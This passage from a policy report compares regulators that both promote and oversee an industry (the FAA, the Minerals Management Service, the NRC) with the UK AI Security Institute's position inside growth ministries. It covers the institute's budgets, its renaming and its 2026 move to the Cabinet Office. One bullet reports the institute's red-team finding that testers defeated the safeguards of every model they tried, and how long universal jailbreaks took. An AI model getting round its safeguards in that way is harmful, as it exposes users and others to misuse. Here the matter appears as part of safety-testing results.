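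Congress changed the mandate that October. Vote Smart's *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996*, a summary for voters, describes the new law as removing the functions related to promoting the airline industry and leaving the FAA to promote only safety. Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, thought the law changed very little. By her account, a footnote in it explained that "encourage" would replace "promote" but that the FAA would go on working as before. Her remark is second-hand, taken from a PBS timeline that a member of an aviation forum reposted in *The FAA's mission has changed awhile back regarding "promoting aviation"*. Congress revised the FAA's duties but kept it as a single agency inside the Transportation Department rather than creating a separate regulator.

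The Boeing 737 MAX is strong evidence that such a revision is not enough. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017, two decades after the reform. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a false reading from a single sensor caused the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. After an investigation, the transportation committee of the House of Representatives concluded in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software, that the FAA had delegated too much, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts after Boeing objected.

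The overruling of experts might be a sign that the FAA's promotional culture had outlived its promotional mandate. A simpler explanation for the delegation is that Boeing had far more engineers than the FAA and knew much more about the aircraft. Rewording the FAA's duties could not change that. A wholly separate safety agency would have had the same problem unless it had the money to hire its own specialists. Congress seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, because the law it passed in December 2020 gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act for it. AI safety institutes depend on developers much as the FAA depended on Boeing.

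### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982, after congressional hearings about inefficiency in offshore operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* lists the agency's missions as managing offshore resources, enforcing safety and environmental rules, and collecting the revenue. The department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had raised concerns about MMS, and the Obama administration was already making changes when the Deepwater Horizon disaster happened.

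In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and started an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On 19 May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar signed an order to break up MMS. The Interior Department's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010) quotes him calling the agency's missions "distinct and conflicting". That October the revenue staff moved to another part of the department, with a separate chain of command. A year later the department divided the rest of MMS into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which leases seabed to companies, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which inspects their operations there.

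According to the Interior Department's *Reorganization of Offshore Energy Agencies*, the presidential commission on the spill found that MMS could not keep pace with the industry because of its conflicting missions and a chronic lack of resources. Splitting the agency dealt with the first cause, but a split alone does not give an understaffed inspectorate more people.

The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* reversed most of the split on 10 July 2026 by merging BOEM and BSEE into one bureau under one director. In the order, the department argues that the root causes of Deepwater Horizon were mainly failures by the companies, not flaws in how it had organised MMS. This is a weak argument for the merger, because companies cause most industrial accidents and safety inspectors exist to catch their mistakes. The department also keeps the revenue office separate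 to avoid conflicts of interest, so it accepts the case against dual roles where money is concerned.

Its argument about duplication is better. The two bureaus had separate executives, computer systems and support staff, although their regional teams already worked from the same cities. In Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*, Erik Milito, head of the National Ocean Industries Association, similarly argued that companies can face inconsistent decisions and delays when two agencies administer the same law. The department also promises to keep all existing safety rules, and the new director has a year to report on what the bureau has done to expand and modernise inspections.

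Former investigators of offshore regulation have warned that the merger could harm safety oversight, according to Stevenson (2026) in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. Senior Democrats had asked for an investigation two days before Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order. The department's 2027 budget may matter more than the merger. Energy Central's *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* reports that it would cut the new bureau's staff and funding while the bureau takes on more oil leasing and the first American offshore mining. If inspections get worse, it will be hard to tell whether the merger or the cuts caused it.

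Burgum could do all this without Congress because Salazar had split the agency by secretarial order too. Congress split the AEC by statute, which partly explains why that split has lasted more than fifty years while the offshore one lasted fifteen.

### What comparisons across agencies show

Famous disasters are a poor sample for judging dual mandates. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) begins with three agencies that commentators blamed for disasters: MMS, the Federal Reserve after the financial crisis, and the Japanese agency that both promoted and oversaw nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima accident. All three combined regulation with other work. But few people investigate a combined agency that does its job well, or notice when a single-purpose regulator does badly for ordinary reasons. Finding out whether combined agencies do worse requires comparing them with single-purpose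 regulators.

Carrigan compared regulators using the scores that the White House budget office gave to federal programmes in the 2000s. Those that also had non-regulatory duties scored worse on average than those without. This result is only suggestive, because the scores reflect how well officials planned and managed a programme at least as much as whether it made anyone safer. Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), looked at a broad set of federal agencies and found that those with more programmes performed worse. The main reason appeared to be that such agencies more often have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms. For example, an agency might have to inspect an oil company and also persuade it to bid for new leases.

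Even so, the book argues that combining missions can be better than separating them, partly because each kind of work can produce information the other needs. The Federal Reserve, for example, both supervises banks and sets interest rates. Defenders of this combination argued that close contact with banks gave it useful data for monetary policy and helped it decide when to lend in an emergency. Opponents, as Carrigan recounts, pointed to the large banks that had failed under its supervision. Both sides could be right, in which case the choice depends on how much the information is worth.

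Carrigan also doubts the usual criticism of MMS, that the pursuit of oil revenue corrupted its safety work. The people who collected the revenue already worked largely apart from the people who oversaw the rigs. The agency's leniency also suited presidents and Congress, who had wanted more domestic oil for years, and large spills had become rare enough to make it look safe. A body with safety as its only mission would have answered to the same politicians. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) treats a regulator's independence from elected officials as a separate design choice. The 2010 order did not increase that independence, since the new bureaus stayed under the Interior Secretary.

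The legal scholar Eric Biber offers a more general explanation of why agencies neglect some of their goals in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). He predicts that an agency will perform poorly on a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. His reasoning is that of the multitask model, applied to whole agencies (Government Executive's *When Goals Collide*, 2008, summarises it from an earlier draft). This reasoning fits MMS quite well, because officials can count barrels and royalties but not the blowouts that an inspector prevented.

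Biber requires both conditions, though. A goal that is hard to measure but doesn't conflict with the agency's other goals may do well inside a larger agency. He also pays particular attention to public land agencies, where splitting looks less useful. If one agency wants to log a forest and another wants to preserve it, somebody still has to decide what happens to the trees. But a split can turn a trade-off that managers used to make privately into an open disagreement between two agencies, which outsiders can follow.

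### Pressure on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC has never merged with a promotional agency, but since 2024 Congress and the White House have pushed it to give more weight to the benefits of nuclear power. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, gave the NRC a year to revise its mission statement. The new statement had to specify that regulation should be efficient and should not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

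The commissioners had to decide whether this made them promoters. Marzano (2025) argued in *Commissioner Marzano's Comments on SECY-24-0083* that it did not. The law still limits a licensing decision to whether there is reasonable assurance of adequate protection for public health and safety. The NRC's staff had concluded that the agency had no authority to consider social costs and benefits. Marzano thought the agency could give benefits "neutral consideration" as long as safety came first, but he rejected a cost-benefit approach to direct safety decisions. Christopher Hanson, then the chair, also read the Act as leaving the agency's independence and authority unchanged.

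The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a new mission statement in January 2025, which World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* compares with the old one. Under the old statement, the NRC licensed and regulated nuclear materials "to provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection". Under the new one, it protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

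President Trump's executive order of May 2025 went much further. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), accuses the NRC of guarding Americans against the most remote risks without proper regard for the cost of such caution. It instructs the agency to:

- consider the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security, in addition to safety, health and the environment;
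- decide on any application for a new reactor within 18 months, with a cap on the hourly fees it can collect from applicants;
- reconsider its radiation limits, which assume that any exposure does some harm;
- cut staff, though the teams that license new reactors may grow.

The order's main evidence is that 133 of the reactors the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, while only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. These figures don't establish how much of the decline was the NRC's fault. According to a report by the Energy Innovation Reform Project, a think tank, Congress raised the NRC's budget by two-thirds in the 2000s to handle applications for a nuclear revival that many people expected. The revival did not come, and the agency shrank again (EIRP, 2026). At least some of the decline therefore happened because companies did not go ahead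 with reactors. The episode also shows that a separate regulator's budget can still rise and fall with the industry it regulates.

The order gave the NRC nine months to propose a complete revision of its regulations and eighteen months to finish it, which put the final deadline in late November 2026. The NRC was still proposing a broad overhaul of its reactor rules on 11 September. In October it finalised its first major reactor rule under the order, which lets companies reuse test data from reactors that the energy and defence departments have tested. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that the NRC still has to evaluate each application itself. After some commenters feared the rule would lower standards, the agency added a passage confirming that safety requirements had not changed.

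On 3 November the NRC published a second rule, which sets strict deadlines for hearings in which members of the public or others contest a licence. The agency dropped a plan to restrict representation by non-lawyers (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). Public comments or second thoughts appear to have softened both rules somewhat.

The latest rule narrows the work of the ACRS, the committee whose report on Fermi 1 the AEC had withheld. Congress established the committee in law the year after that affair. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the NRC will no longer have to send the committee licence renewal applications, and that the committee will lose its triennial reviews of the agency's safety research. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December. In Newsroom America's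 *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defends the change as a way to focus the experts on new and important safety questions. That is a reasonable aim, since a seventh reactor of a familiar design probably needs less expert attention than the first. But the NRC will have more say over which questions the committee sees, and the committee is most useful when it notices something the agency has overlooked.

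The NRC is also losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the most senior and experienced staff were leaving, and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House's budget proposal for 2027 would remove nearly 200 more full-time posts. The legal test for a licence is the same as it was in 2023, but fewer people have to apply it in less time. A government can therefore change a lot about oversight while leaving a separate regulator formally intact. There is no evidence here that the NRC has licensed an unsafe reactor, though any effect on safety could take years to appear.

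### Powers that most AI safety institutes lack

All of these bodies have legal power over companies. The NRC can refuse to license a reactor, the FAA can ground an aircraft, and the offshore inspectors can shut down a platform. They can also seek fines. For instance, the Environmental Law Reporter's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* sets out a civil penalty for a nuclear company's director who knows of a serious safety defect and fails to report it. Among the AI safety institutes, only the European Union's AI Office can enforce a law, so the American cases apply to it most directly.

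AI safety institutes cannot grant or refuse licences, so a conflict of interest would take a different form in them than it did in the AEC, which could skew a licensing decision in a project's favour. A ministry that wanted good news about AI would have to discourage an awkward test, delay a report or cut the institute's budget. Outsiders would find these actions harder to notice than a conditional permit, which is an argument for separation. But an institute that nobody has to obey can do less with its independence. Even the FAA, which had a legal right to information about the 737 MAX, did not learn what it needed to know about the software, and most institutes can rely only on developers' goodwill.

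The drawbacks of a split are also different for AI. Offshore companies complained about dealing with two agencies under one law, but an AI developer that needs no permit has little reason to object if the testers move to another ministry. The move may affect the institute more, because most institutes depend on treasury funding, whereas the NRC can charge applicants for its time.

It would be hard to tell whether splitting promotion of AI from oversight had worked. Even in aviation and nuclear power, which have decades of accident records, the effect of a reorganisation is hard to separate from better engineering or a year with few accidents by chance. AI has no comparable record of the harms that the institutes were set up to prevent, and some of those harms have never happened.

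## United Kingdom, 2023 to mid-2026: a safety institute inside a growth ministry

Britain's AI safety institute began as a taskforce for building AI and spreading its use. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, a UK government press release from April 2023, announced £100 million for the new Foundation Model Taskforce to develop "sovereign" British capability in foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure and on procurement for public services, where ministers expected the first pilots within six months. It would also help direct about £900 million the Budget had set aside for a supercomputer and the AI Research Resource. Its brief also included safety, but largely to make businesses and the public confident enough to adopt the technology.

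### How the brief narrowed

In April, ministers had wanted to spend the taskforce's £100 million on infrastructure and procurement, but the emphasis changed within two months. In June the government made Ian Hogarth chair of the taskforce. He was a technology investor who had published an article calling for a slower race towards "God-like" AI. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* said safety research would be a key focus in the months before the Bletchley Park summit. Hogarth was also recruiting, and a forum post, *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, quotes him as having "£100m to spend on AI safety".

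In September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Hogarth described its mission as building a research team to evaluate risks from the most advanced models. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be assessing their own models. This argument supported independence from the companies but left open whether the testers should also be independent of a ministry that wanted those companies to invest in Britain.

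The formal brief changed more slowly. Twelve days after the renaming, ministers still gave the taskforce three jobs in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023): safety research, strengthening British AI capability, and finding public-sector uses for frontier models. In November the government gave AISI only the safety research and kept the other two jobs in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) as policy functions.

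A parliamentary committee later asked Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, about the change of emphasis. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he conceded that the tone of the government's March 2023 AI white paper had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety. He said much of the government's effort since then had gone into the taskforce, the institute and the summit. The government seems to have separated the safety work more because of the summit than because of any theory about conflicting duties.

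### AISI's position in the department

AISI belonged to DSIT until July 2026, when a new government moved it to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reported. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, called itself "a start-up inside government" but had very little formal independence. DSIT's top civil servant answered for its spending, DSIT ministers answered for it in Parliament, and the Treasury applied the same controls to it as to the rest of the department. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary.

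AISI kept the same chair and department. Camrose (2024) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that by May 2024 it reported directly to the Technology Secretary, and that it would publish its findings where appropriate, after taking account of commercial secrets and national security. AISI had its own leadership and, in the 2025 spending tables, its own budget line, but it had no statutory mandate and its parent department had a growth mission.

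Hogarth called frontier AI researchers some of the hardest people in the world to hire. When he arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed roughly 1,500 civil servants, only one of them a frontier AI researcher. The taskforce made it easier for outsiders to join. Its research director, Yarin Gal, kept his post at Oxford, and the founders of a non-profit came on secondment. Hogarth's *Second progress report* (2023) said in October that the research team had tripled. The AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers by the following spring, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024).

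The number passed 100 by January 2026, according to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on the government's main growth programme for AI. The recruits included former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. DSIT credited a government recruitment team whose members had worked at technology companies, and listed the team among its measures for attracting talent to Britain. AISI's growth weakens the objection that a safety body will struggle to find staff. However, AISI had help from a growth ministry's recruiters, which a body under a distant ministry might not get.

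Ministers gave AISI no regulatory powers, although for a time they planned to establish it in law. The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In October 2024 Feryal Clark, then a junior minister at DSIT, told Parliament that the government also intended to put the institute on a statutory footing (Clark, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*). In March 2025 she still spoke of an ambition to legislate (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). But in July, when an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, she replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In October 2025, when asked in the Lords about binding regulatory functions, Lloyd began by describing the institute's research (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

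AISI's lack of powers came up again in the Commons in 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*, the official record of the debate, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok from producing over 3 million such images. Just before she spoke, a minister had told another MP that some AI rules were mandatory, with voluntary requirements in addition. Dodds's complaint is really about the law, which gives AISI no power to hold back a product.

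### The growth programmes

DSIT gave its growth programmes a common framework in January 2025 with the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a list of 50 actions on computing, data, skills and adoption. A year later, it reported that it had met 38 of them. By then it had designated five AI Growth Zones, where the government helps data centres get planning permission and electricity, and it claimed the zones had generated £28.2 billion in investment.

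The AI Research Resource grew quickly too. DSIT launched the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in July 2025, earmarked up to £250 million for more cloud computing, and announced a sixfold expansion of supercomputer capacity in Cambridge.

Other parts of the department also took over the capability and public-service work that AISI had left behind. The Incubator for AI builds AI software for the public sector. One of its tools, Minute, takes notes at meetings and had reached 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities by January 2026. By early 2025, the new Government Digital Service, then part of DSIT, was responsible for developing such products and spreading them across government (Clark, 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence*).

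DSIT set up the Sovereign AI Unit in November 2025 to build British capability, with up to £500 million to invest in and support British AI companies. Its early projects included £8 million for a dataset to help AI discover drugs. DSIT planned the unit's next phase for April 2026, with the venture capitalist James Wise as chair. By July, the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, described the Sovereign AI fund as established. Together, the unit and the Incubator cover most of what the Foundation Model Taskforce was first meant to do.

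Safety work and growth work continued to support each other in places. Hogarth's taskforce helped set up Isambard-AI, and the government promised AISI priority on the AI Research Resource. DSIT, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre later started a joint research programme on secure computers for AI. In the multitask model's terms, these tasks were at least partly complementary, which counts against a full split.

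### The £66 million and the £240 million

Journalists often quote two figures for AISI's budget, £66 million and £240 million, which come from official tables but cover different years. In April 2025 DSIT (2025) allocated AISI £66 million for the 2025–26 financial year. That October DSIT (2025) published plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, or £240 million in total. The two figures are easy to misread together. A column in Mint, for example, said AISI had received £240 million from the government in 2025 and had an annual budget of about £66 million, but the four-year funding period had not started when DSIT announced it.

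AISI's planned annual budget fell by 9% in April 2026, to £60 million, and stays flat until 2030. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in the final year will buy only what £56.5 million buys in the first. DSIT's total research budget is growing, from £13.9 billion in 2025–26 to an average of £14.6 billion a year over the next four years. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, rises from £184 million to £400 million a year.

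The official record is less exact for earlier years. The £100 million of April 2023 was start-up money for the whole taskforce, whose brief then still included capability and public-service work. AISI's founding paper promised yearly funding until 2030 but gave no figure, so its readers could not have checked whether £66 million or £60 million kept the promise.

Growth programmes usually got larger sums:

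| Programme | Amount | Years covered |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Taskforce | £100 million | From April 2023, as a total |
| AISI | £66 million | 2025–26 |
| AISI | £240 million | 2026–27 to 2029–30, at £60 million a year |
| AI Exemplars (AI tools for public services) | £42 million | 2025–26 |
| UKRI's AI funding | £1.6 billion | 2026–27 to 2029–30 |
| Expansion of the AI Research Resource | £1 billion | To 2030 |
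| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | Announced as a total |
| AI hardware plan | £1.1 billion | Announced as a total |

The figure for the AI Exemplars comes from a budget memorandum published by the UK Parliament. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* describes AI as the biggest single area of investment for the period at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister said the hardware plan included up to £400 million to buy new types of chip. In Hansard's *UK Research Innovation*, another minister promised "£1 billion of free compute" for British researchers and scientists.

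Adding up the growth figures would probably count some money twice. UKRI's £1.6 billion includes work it does for DSIT, and its 2025–26 budget already contained the AI Research Resource. The safest comparison is between AISI and UKRI, which have separate lines in the same spending plans. UKRI will spend an average of £400 million a year on AI, almost seven times AISI's £60 million. AISI gets 13% of the combined total, well below the one-third that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues recommended for safety and ethical use, though some of UKRI's grants may also go to safety.

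AISI may have enough money despite its small share, because supercomputers cost far more than researchers and AISI can use some of the computers that the growth budget pays for. The trend in its funding is more worrying than the level, since the institute has to keep building harder tests as models improve. In a footnote to the October table, DSIT wrote that the funding would "maintain current operations". That fits the figures better than the account DSIT gave three months later in its progress report on the Action Plan, where it described the same £240 million as backing to expand AISI's work on testing, safety research and resilience.

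The budget line was also not ring-fenced. DSIT said in October that it would manage research money in "a more agile way", moving some of it between years, reallocating underspends and giving lower priority to investments that were not delivering. It advised readers to treat the figures as a guide. For example, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency was allocated £184 million for 2025–26, but DSIT's accounts for the year record £152 million. A spending chart in the same accounts gives separate figures for items as small as £8 million but none for AISI, so it does not show whether AISI received or spent the amount in DSIT's published plan.

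### What the department measured

The multitask model predicts that a ministry with both duties will put more effort into the one it can measure. DSIT's choice of statistics makes this a reasonable worry. Its annual report for 2025–26 (DSIT, 2026) has six indicators for growth, including the number of new start-ups worth more than $1 billion. It has four for technology adoption, including the share of businesses that use AI, which rose from 10% in January 2024 to 25% in January 2026. AISI's work comes under a third goal, technology that people can trust. The only indicator for that goal is the share of adults who have recently seen potentially harmful material online. AISI could hardly affect that share by testing whether models are skilled at making weapons.

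DSIT's list of its ten principal risks has a similar gap. It includes failing to spot economically important technologies but nothing about dangerous AI models. This is weaker evidence, because such a list covers threats to the department's own plans and leaves out many dangers to the country.

Ministers also tended to describe AISI in terms of growth. One parliamentary answer (*Artificial Intelligence*, UK Parliament, 2025) included it in a programme to build national capacity and speed up adoption. When an MP asked about risk modelling, Narayan (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) replied that the institute worked with security experts "to ensure AI technology delivers on its potential for UK growth".

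None of this visibly drew people away from safety work. AISI's technical staff more than tripled between spring 2024 and January 2026, while the department was pursuing the Action Plan. Having its own leaders and recruits may have shielded the institute from the department's adoption targets, as supporters of a separate organisation would expect. Support from two successive governments is another possible explanation, and the British case alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

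### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the team's essential work on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also presented the change as part of the growth agenda, arguing that the prosperity promised in the Action Plan would be impossible unless the government dealt with the risks. DSIT's (2025) press release likewise linked the "reset" to the plan, which had been published a few weeks before.

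Bias and freedom of speech were outside the new remit. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was handling these matters through other schemes, such as a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. He told Parliament that the institute's priorities had always been the ones its new name described, which was only partly true. The 2023 founding paper had listed effects on society as one of four areas for early testing, with examples including biased outputs, discrimination and harm to democracy. It had also suggested that AISI might develop ways to check training data for bias.

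In practice AISI kept some of its work on society, since it later published a study in *Science* of political and other persuasion by AI. Kyle also gave AISI new work. He created a criminal misuse team to do research with the Home Office, and told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers made them available to download. The risk that people might lose control of AI stayed in the remit too, and Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

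People who feared that "security" meant giving up on catastrophic risks had little reason to object to the new task list, but more reason to worry about how it was set. No statute listed AISI's tasks, so Kyle could drop one subject and add another by announcement, and a later minister could have removed the work on loss of control just as easily.

### The "AI Solutions Institute" proposal

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted a much bigger change. Its statement appears in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which promotes policies to speed up innovation. Ayesha Bhatti, the center's head of digital policy for Britain and the EU, argued that the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute", a global hub for best practices in putting AI to use. She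 thought this would do more for progress in AI than concentrating on a narrow set of risks. She added that China, France and the United States were focusing more on adoption, and that the recent AI summit in Paris had raised doubts about AISI's relevance. She also thought the new name achieved little, because AISI had always dealt mainly with extreme risks.

Her last point is largely right, but the proposal would have returned AISI to something like the taskforce's first brief. DSIT already had other teams and much more money for that work. Its innovation agency was helping businesses adopt AI, and the Incubator was doing the same for public services. The share of businesses using AI rose from 16% in January 2025 to 25% a year later without a Solutions Institute. Turning AISI into another adoption body might have increased adoption a little, but it would have ended most of the government's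 own testing of frontier models.

By July 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and, according to DSIT, secured access agreements with the major developers. It published the main results in December 2025 in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises:

- **Hacking.** Models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that could require up to ten years of experience.
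- **Programming.** Models could complete software tasks that take an hour more than 40% of the time, compared with less than 5% two years earlier.
- **Biology and chemistry.** Models outperformed researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts to succeed at laboratory work that had been beyond them.
- **Safeguards.** AISI's testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried. However, the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method for defeating a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase.

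The hacking results were soon out of date. AISI estimated in the report that the length of some cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months, and Help Net Security later reported that progress had overtaken earlier projections. By mid-2026, GPT-5.5 was passing about 71% of AISI's expert-level tasks. The tasks may have changed, so this figure is not exactly comparable with the 2025 results. Still, a government that had stopped testing would have had to rely on developers and outside researchers to learn about the improvement.

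DSIT cautioned that these controlled tests did not measure risk in the real world. A model that breaks into a simulated network does not face an alert, experienced security team. The improvement in safeguards is also hard to credit to AISI in particular. The institute reports flaws to developers so they can fix them before wide release, but developers also have their own testers and reasons to avoid a scandal.

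Bhatti's doubts about AISI's relevance are harder to answer than her case for a new mission, because developers and ministers can ignore everything AISI finds. But her aim of helping people use AI well depends partly on AISI's tests. A bank that wants to give a chatbot access to customers' accounts needs to know that testers have defeated the safeguards of every model they tried, and how many hours it took them. The bank would have less reason to trust these findings if they came from an institute whose main job was to persuade banks to buy chatbots.

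## United Kingdom, July to December 2026: a move to the Cabinet Office and a new Budget

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT on his first day in office. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), its main functions went to three places:

- The business department took over science and innovation, and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. It supports new technology from basic research to the growth of firms.
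- The culture department took over telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service.
- The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, took over AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector, and AISI.

Downing Street's staff and the core of the Cabinet Office now share a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, so AISI's move to the Cabinet Office brought it much closer to the Prime Minister.

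AISI also moved away from most of the money for building up an AI industry, so the ministers in charge of industrial funding can no longer pay for a delayed chip project out of its budget without the Treasury's help. But if the AI Research Resource followed science funding to the business department, as seems likely, AISI now depends on another department for its promised priority on those computers.

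AISI still belongs to a department with a growth mission. The Cabinet Office leads on AI adoption across the Civil Service, and the fact sheet presents the transfer of AISI, AI strategy and public-sector adoption as a way "to deliver this step change". The step change is faster adoption, which is an odd reason to move a testing institute. The Prime Minister's office also gained a new AI Taskforce to use AI for growth, prosperity and better public services.

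The Cabinet Office's conflict of interest is a little different from DSIT's. DSIT was trying to attract investment from AI companies, whereas the Cabinet Office mainly wants officials to use AI. A minister who has just given a chatbot to thousands of civil servants will not want to read that its safeguards fail. But the government itself suffers if they do, so a department that uses AI has more reason to want an honest test than one that only seeks investment.

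### Who runs the Sovereign AI Fund

The split from industrial funding is also incomplete. The business magazine Raconteur reported in July that the business department and the Cabinet Office shared governance of the Sovereign AI Fund, which DSIT had opened in April to invest in British AI companies. Raconteur is the only source for this, as the fact sheet does not mention the fund. The report does fit the ministerial arrangements, since Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, holds a joint post in the two departments and attends Cabinet.

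Nobody has publicly explained how the departments divide decisions about particular investments. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, doubted that Narayan would oversee much AI policy day to day. The business department had responsibilities for AI adoption and emerging technologies, and the Incubator for AI had moved to the culture department.

If Raconteur is right, AISI's parent has a say over public stakes in companies whose models AISI could one day test. This conflict of interest is remote for now, because AISI mainly tests frontier models from American developers, but it would become a real problem if the fund helped a British company build one.

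### The government's reasons and the Institute for Government's criticism

The government argued that technology and innovation are "not separate sectors of our economy" but the basis of every industry and public service. Ball reports that ministers wanted to embed technology policy across government rather than isolate it in one department. That reasoning, applied strictly, would have split AISI's teams among the departments that deal with weapons, crime and health. Burnham kept the institute together at the centre of government, so he evidently made an exception for safety testing or saw it as part of AI strategy.

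The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the decision a mistake. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop argued that DSIT had been able to consider AI as a whole, together with other new technologies and the government's digital strategy. The AI minister now had responsibilities in two departments, neither of which housed the Government Digital Service. All three successor departments had wider briefs than DSIT, so she expected coordination to get harder. She also wrote that reorganisation could cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity. Raconteur cited an Institute for Government estimate of at least £15 million in immediate costs for each new department. £15 million is a quarter of AISI's planned annual budget.

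She also doubted that moving AI to the centre would improve adoption, because the Government Digital Service had struggled to transform public services when it was in the Cabinet Office. Ball, however, says the service had considerable early success and relied on the Cabinet Office's power to push reluctant departments. The two may have different years in mind.

Dunlop's criticism is mostly about growth and digital services, and applies less to AISI, which kept its own directors and its task. Disruption was a more immediate danger for AISI. According to Raconteur, Ian Hogarth, still AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. There were small signs of disorder. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting, and at the end of November AISI's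 website still described it as part of DSIT. AISI continued its testing, and examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September.

Some observers thought DSIT had been too close to the industry. Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government whom Ball quotes, listed deference to American technology companies and AI hype among the department's faults, along with low morale and constant restructuring. If he was right, AISI may have gained some independence by leaving DSIT.

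### The October Budget, line by line

The new government's first Budget, on 28 October, gave AISI a large increase. The Chancellor, John Healey, had announced most of the AI package four days earlier in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). After the Budget, the technology industry's trade body listed the measures again in techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), with some differences:

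| Budget line | HM Treasury, 24 October (£ million) | techUK, after the Budget (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | 165 |
| AI Security Institute | 120 | 120 |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | 70 |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | 60 |
| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 | 60 |
| Sovereign AI's R&D Procurement Scheme | 60 | 80 |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | 18 | 18–20 |
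| AI Pathfinder Fund | not listed | 60 |
| Local AI partnerships | 30 | 30 |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 | 23 |
| AI Challenge Prize | 15 | 15 |
| Sum of these lines | 621 | 701–703 |

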